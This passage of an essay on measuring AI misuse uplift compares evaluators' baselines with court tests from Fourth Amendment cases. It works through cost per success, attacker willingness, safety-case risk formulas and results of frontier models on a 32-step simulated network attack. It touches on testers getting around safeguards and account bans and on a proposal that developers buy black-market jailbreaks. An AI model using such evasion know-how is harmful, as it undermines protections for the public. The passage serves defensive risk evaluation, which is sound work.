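| *Kyllo*, on information the police could not otherwise get | Could this actor get the result otherwise, at a price it could pay? | Success without the model, given a stated budget, deadline and set of tools |
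| Alito's opinion in *Jones*, on the cost of tracking | By what factor did the cost per success fall? | All spending, including on failures, divided by the number of successes |
| The mosaic theory | What do the steps achieve together? | Complete attempts, or the chance of each step once the earlier ones have succeeded |
| *Chatrie*, on a database of everyone's movements | What does the tool make possible, whatever one use of it produced? | Repeated attempts at a stated budget |
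| *Kyllo*, on the privacy of 1791 | Against which fixed date is it judged? | The same comparison with a dated list of tools |

### What the actor could afford

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares causing harm to climbing a ladder. Each actor starts with some of the rungs, AI supplies others, and some may still be missing. The same model could supply every rung a trained team lacks and still leave an amateur far from the top.

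Money is often one of the things an attacker lacks. Suppose a lone attacker has $30,000. A tool that cuts the price of a reliable method from $10 million to $1 million passes the tenfold test, but this attacker still cannot afford the method. Cutting the price of a different method from $40,000 to $20,000 only halves it, but brings that method within the attacker's budget. An evaluator therefore needs to know the attacker's budget as well as the ratio of the two prices.

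Developers often leave out such details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for setting a threshold at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. Adding a budget and a date would let two evaluators run the same test, though it would not define "material."

The cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Suppose an attempt costs $2,000 without AI and works 10% of the time, so each success costs $20,000. With AI, an attempt costs $500 but works only 5% of the time, so each success costs $10,000. In this example, AI cuts the cost per success by half, although it cuts the cost per attempt by three quarters.

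If nobody succeeds without AI, an evaluator can still estimate a minimum for the average cost per success. After 50 failures in 50 attempts at $2,000 each, the true success rate is probably below about 6%, so a success would cost at least about $34,000 on average. This estimate is more informative than Vaccaro and colleagues' novel-capability flag alone.

### When cheaper is as dangerous as more capable

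A simple formula combines the two kinds of change:

expected successes = interested actors × share willing to bear the cost × chance of success

Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out an attack, but only 0.1% are willing to spend the necessary time and money. Those ten people each have a 1% chance of success. The table compares this starting point with cases where a tool reduces the time and money needed, raises the chance of success, or does both.

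| Situation | Willing share | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Cheaper | 2% | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| More capable | 0.1% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Both | 2% | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The cheaper tool and the more capable one each raise the expected number of successes by a factor of 20, but a typical uplift trial would detect only the more capable tool's effect. Everyone in a trial has already agreed to attempt the task, so comparing success rates cannot show whether a tool would lead more people to try.

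The two tools also call for different safeguards. If a developer added identity checks and waiting periods that delayed each attacker by several weeks, most of the 190 newcomers drawn in by the cheaper tool might give up, and expected successes would fall back toward 0.1. But the ten people using the more capable tool were willing to bear a high cost from the start, so many would probably continue. A better safeguard against them would be to block the specific help that raised their chance of success from 1% to 20%. That would do little about the 200 people using the cheaper tool, whose chance was never above 1%.

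Delays and checks also burden legitimate users. Mowshowitz argues in *Levels of Friction* that less friction is better by default, but that society often relies on it to limit activities that harm others. That is a reason to add delays and checks only to the few uses where attackers save the most.

The risks differ even when the expected number of successes is the same. About 198 attempts with the cheaper tool would fail, which would give the police many more chances to notice someone, but the failed attempts could also injure people. The formula also leaves out differences in how much damage each success does.

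The willing share is the hardest number to estimate. Researchers could estimate it roughly for common frauds from what happened when earlier tools became cheaper. For attacks that hardly anyone has tried, they would have to guess.

### Time, effort and a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

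Their model uses two curves. The *time-cost curve* gives a novice's chance of success after spending a certain amount of time. The *willingness-to-pay distribution* describes how much time different novices would spend before giving up. Putting the two together gives the risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how common it is for someone to spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Clymer and colleagues calculate uplift as R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (Their printed formula for the case with no assistant contains the curve for an unsafeguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

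An invented example with 100 attempts a year shows how this works. The percentages are chances of success.

| Time spent | Attempts | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Three months | 30 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| One year | 10 | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected successes | | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 2.3 expected successes a year. The safeguards reduce that to 0.6.

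To estimate the effect of safeguards, the developer pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes them. Suppose a novice could use an unrestricted assistant to get 30 useful answers in ten days, but would need another 20 days to get around the safeguards. After 30 days, that novice has made only the progress that would have taken ten days without the safeguards. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate group of testers tries to evade.

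One proposed safeguard is meant to keep the price of misuse high. The developer would buy jailbreaks (methods of getting around safeguards) on black markets whenever their price fell below what a novice might pay. Surden wanted lawmakers to consider replacing an obstacle that technology had removed, and under this proposal a company would do something similar with its own money.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain numbers. Its main limitation for comparing cheaper tools with more capable ones is that it fixes the number of attempts. A tool that saves time raises the estimated risk, because people who were going to try anyway get further before they give up. But the model leaves out anyone who tries only because the attack has become easier. In the example with 10,000 people, it would count the original ten and miss the other 190.

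### Estimating who would try

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method behind the group's nine cyberattack models. The researchers start by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber examples alone give 560 combinations, so they keep only the most plausible and informative ones. For each of these scenarios, they estimate the number of attackers and the other factors in the expected loss, first with little or no AI and then with AI.

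Because the number of attackers is a separate quantity, experts can raise it if they think AI would attract less skilled people. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a better chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but they did not model this effect. Omitting it can make an estimate much too low, because the number of attackers is multiplied by the chance of success. In the earlier example, an analyst who raised the chance of success to 20% but left the willing share at 0.1% would predict two successes, when the right answer might be 40.

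Murray and colleagues also considered measuring costs, but preferred probabilities because a cost model has to convert time, money and knowledge into a single unit. They concede that costs might give a simpler notion of uplift. Another team they cite counted any step that used at least 10% of an attack's resources as a bottleneck, then estimated how much AI reduced the cost of that step. An evaluator who wants to know whether a capability is new or only cheaper needs both measures, since a probability alone does not show who has the resources to make the attempt.

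Checking such a model is difficult. In one test, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probability estimates, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to those three. The result is reassuring, but it comes from only one expert. Researchers can also compare predictions with later events. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for sophisticated biological attacks, because there is essentially no modern record of them. The lack of attacks limits how high the estimates can plausibly go, but it cannot confirm them.

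### What the steps achieve together

Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is:

0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%

If AI raises each chance to 70%, the result is:

0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 17%

Each of the five steps is only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the whole attack is more than five times as likely to succeed. Testing each step separately could show five modest gains and miss the large one. Large gains on most steps can also leave the whole attack unlikely to succeed. If AI made four steps certain and left the fifth at 1%, the attack would still have only a 1% chance of success.

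Kerr complained that the mosaic theory gave courts no principled way to choose which observations to add together. Evaluators have an easier task, because an attack scenario already specifies which steps one actor must complete for one result. Their difficulty is in combining the steps, because multiplying the separate probabilities of success gives the wrong overall probability if the steps are not independent.

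The most obvious reason is that the same skill can help with every step. If half of all novices have the skill to complete every step and the other half can complete none, each step has a 50% success rate. Multiplying those rates would again give 3%, but half of the novices would succeed. The solution is to multiply the success rates for each step among people who have completed the earlier ones. In this example, those rates are 50% for the first step and 100% for the rest, which gives the correct answer of 50%.

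Repeated attempts can also be less independent than they look. If a model fails at a step because it lacks some knowledge, ten more tries may fail for the same reason. An intruder whose activity is easy to detect at one step may alert the defenders and make every later step harder.

An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a step. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. Murray and colleagues treat this differently from cases where choosing one route rules out the other. Anterola and colleagues warn that counting only one of several routes makes an attack look less likely than it is.

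The safest approach is to test whole attacks where possible. Anterola and colleagues collected results from the British AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated network attack. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Mythos Preview had finished only 3 of 10 attempts in an earlier set of runs, and with so few attempts, chance could explain much of the gap between the two models. Still, the average number of steps was a poor guide to how often a model would complete the attack.

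### Beyond a single use or a single release

In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court looked beyond the two hours of data that the police took. An evaluator can similarly ask what a model could do across many attempts and targets. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, someone who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

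What an attacker can do with a model depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) it can use. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit on the 32-step attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. They propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the attack at all within a fixed limit of 100 million tokens. To avoid depending on one lucky run, they want the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the method they chose, however, any single success meets that condition. A developer who wanted more certainty would have to require, for example, two successes or a lower bound above some small percentage.

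Comparing against the tools of a fixed date deals with the rising baseline, a problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also describes. An evaluator can report this comparison alongside one with the models now available. Suppose a success cost $50,000 with the tools of 2021, costs $6,000 with current models and would cost $5,000 with a new one. The new model would cut the current cost by a sixth, while AI as a whole would have cut the 2021 cost by nine tenths. The comparison with current models is more relevant to whether withholding the new model would help, and the comparison with 2021 to how much society should spend on defenses.

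### Three results reconsidered

In the experiment on identifying pseudonymous writers, the main change was in cost, from the $150 an investigator might charge to $4. Far more people will pay $4, so the number of attempts could grow even faster than the success rate. Limits on bulk searches would help protect a whole forum but would hardly hinder someone looking for one person.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no sign that AI reduced the work needed per success. If everyone had worked for all eight weeks, the group with AI would have spent 154 weeks of work for each success and the group without it about 122. These figures are very rough because there were only nine successes. The researchers also estimated, by pooling results across tasks, that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Multiplying that across the three core tasks would predict nearly three times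 as many people completing all of them, but slightly fewer people did so with AI than without it. The pooled estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with this result, but the mismatch is a good reason to prefer the measured result for the whole sequence to an estimate multiplied from single tasks.

The Zero Energy network test measured complete break-ins, so it required no multiplication, but it had no human team for comparison, so we can't tell by what factor the cost fell. If the model has made such attacks both cheaper and more likely to work, the risk could grow as it does in the last row of the table, from 0.1 expected successes to 40. The risk also depends on the damage from each success, which was close to zero for the attack on HAWK.

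### Objections to the comparison

One objection to using the courts' tests is that courts ask what privacy people can reasonably expect, while evaluators estimate how likely a harm is. The scan of Danny Kyllo's home was a search even if it hurt nobody, and a model can be dangerous without violating anyone's expectation of privacy. Judges do consider probability when they issue warrants, but they need a "fair probability" of finding evidence, not an estimate of how likely the tool is to cause harm. The best reply is that an evaluator needs to borrow only the comparison of what an actor can do with and without a tool, and can ignore the legal conclusion.

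The objection still shows that the legal tests cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Other fields have set a limit directly, but AI developers have not agreed on one. In aviation, for example, Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft's safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

A second difference is that courts can order the state to get a warrant, but no one can make an anonymous criminal ask a judge before using a model. The developer of a closed model can do part of a judge's job by checking customers' identities, restricting the most dangerous functions and closing accounts. These controls may have to be very effective, though. In an illustrative calculation for the most advanced models, Anterola and colleagues found that to keep the added damage from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year, a developer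 would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. They do not claim that any existing system achieves this. Such controls don't work for an open model, because the developer has no control over access after release. The comparison with the courts' tests can then inform only the decision whether to publish the model and how other people defend against its misuse.

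The courts have also moved their lines a great deal. Wiretapping did not count as a search in 1928 but did by 1967. Judges have also been inconsistent about the baseline, as *Knotts* and *Kyllo* show. An evaluator who copied the courts' method of choosing a baseline would inherit this problem. But evaluators can do something judges usually can't: write down the actor, budget, tools and date before seeing any results. The shifting case law is a good argument for doing so, because it shows how easily people can choose a comparison that suits the answer they want.

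The hardest objection to answer comes from *Chatrie*. The Court held that taking even a small amount of location data counts as a search, whereas AI safety frameworks depend on thresholds. Part of the reply is that quantity still matters under the ruling. In the same opinion, Kagan wrote that a warrant must be specific about scope, which usually includes the area and period the search covers. The kind of data determines whether officers need a warrant, and the amount then affects what the warrant may allow. AI rules could similarly require a full assessment of any model that completed even one realistic attack from start to finish, then use the measured risk to set how strict its safeguards must be.

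The Court's reasons for avoiding a numerical limit apply to AI as well. Officers with a six-hour allowance could make two requests, and a developer with a limit for each model could split a dangerous ability between two models that people then use together. Tests should therefore cover the combinations of tools that an attacker could assemble. But AI rules need a minimum, because almost any capable model gives someone a little help with something harmful, as search engines and textbooks do, and regulators could not fully assess every such model. The Court could treat every request for phone-location data as a search, with no minimum, because the police can then ask a judge for a warrant.
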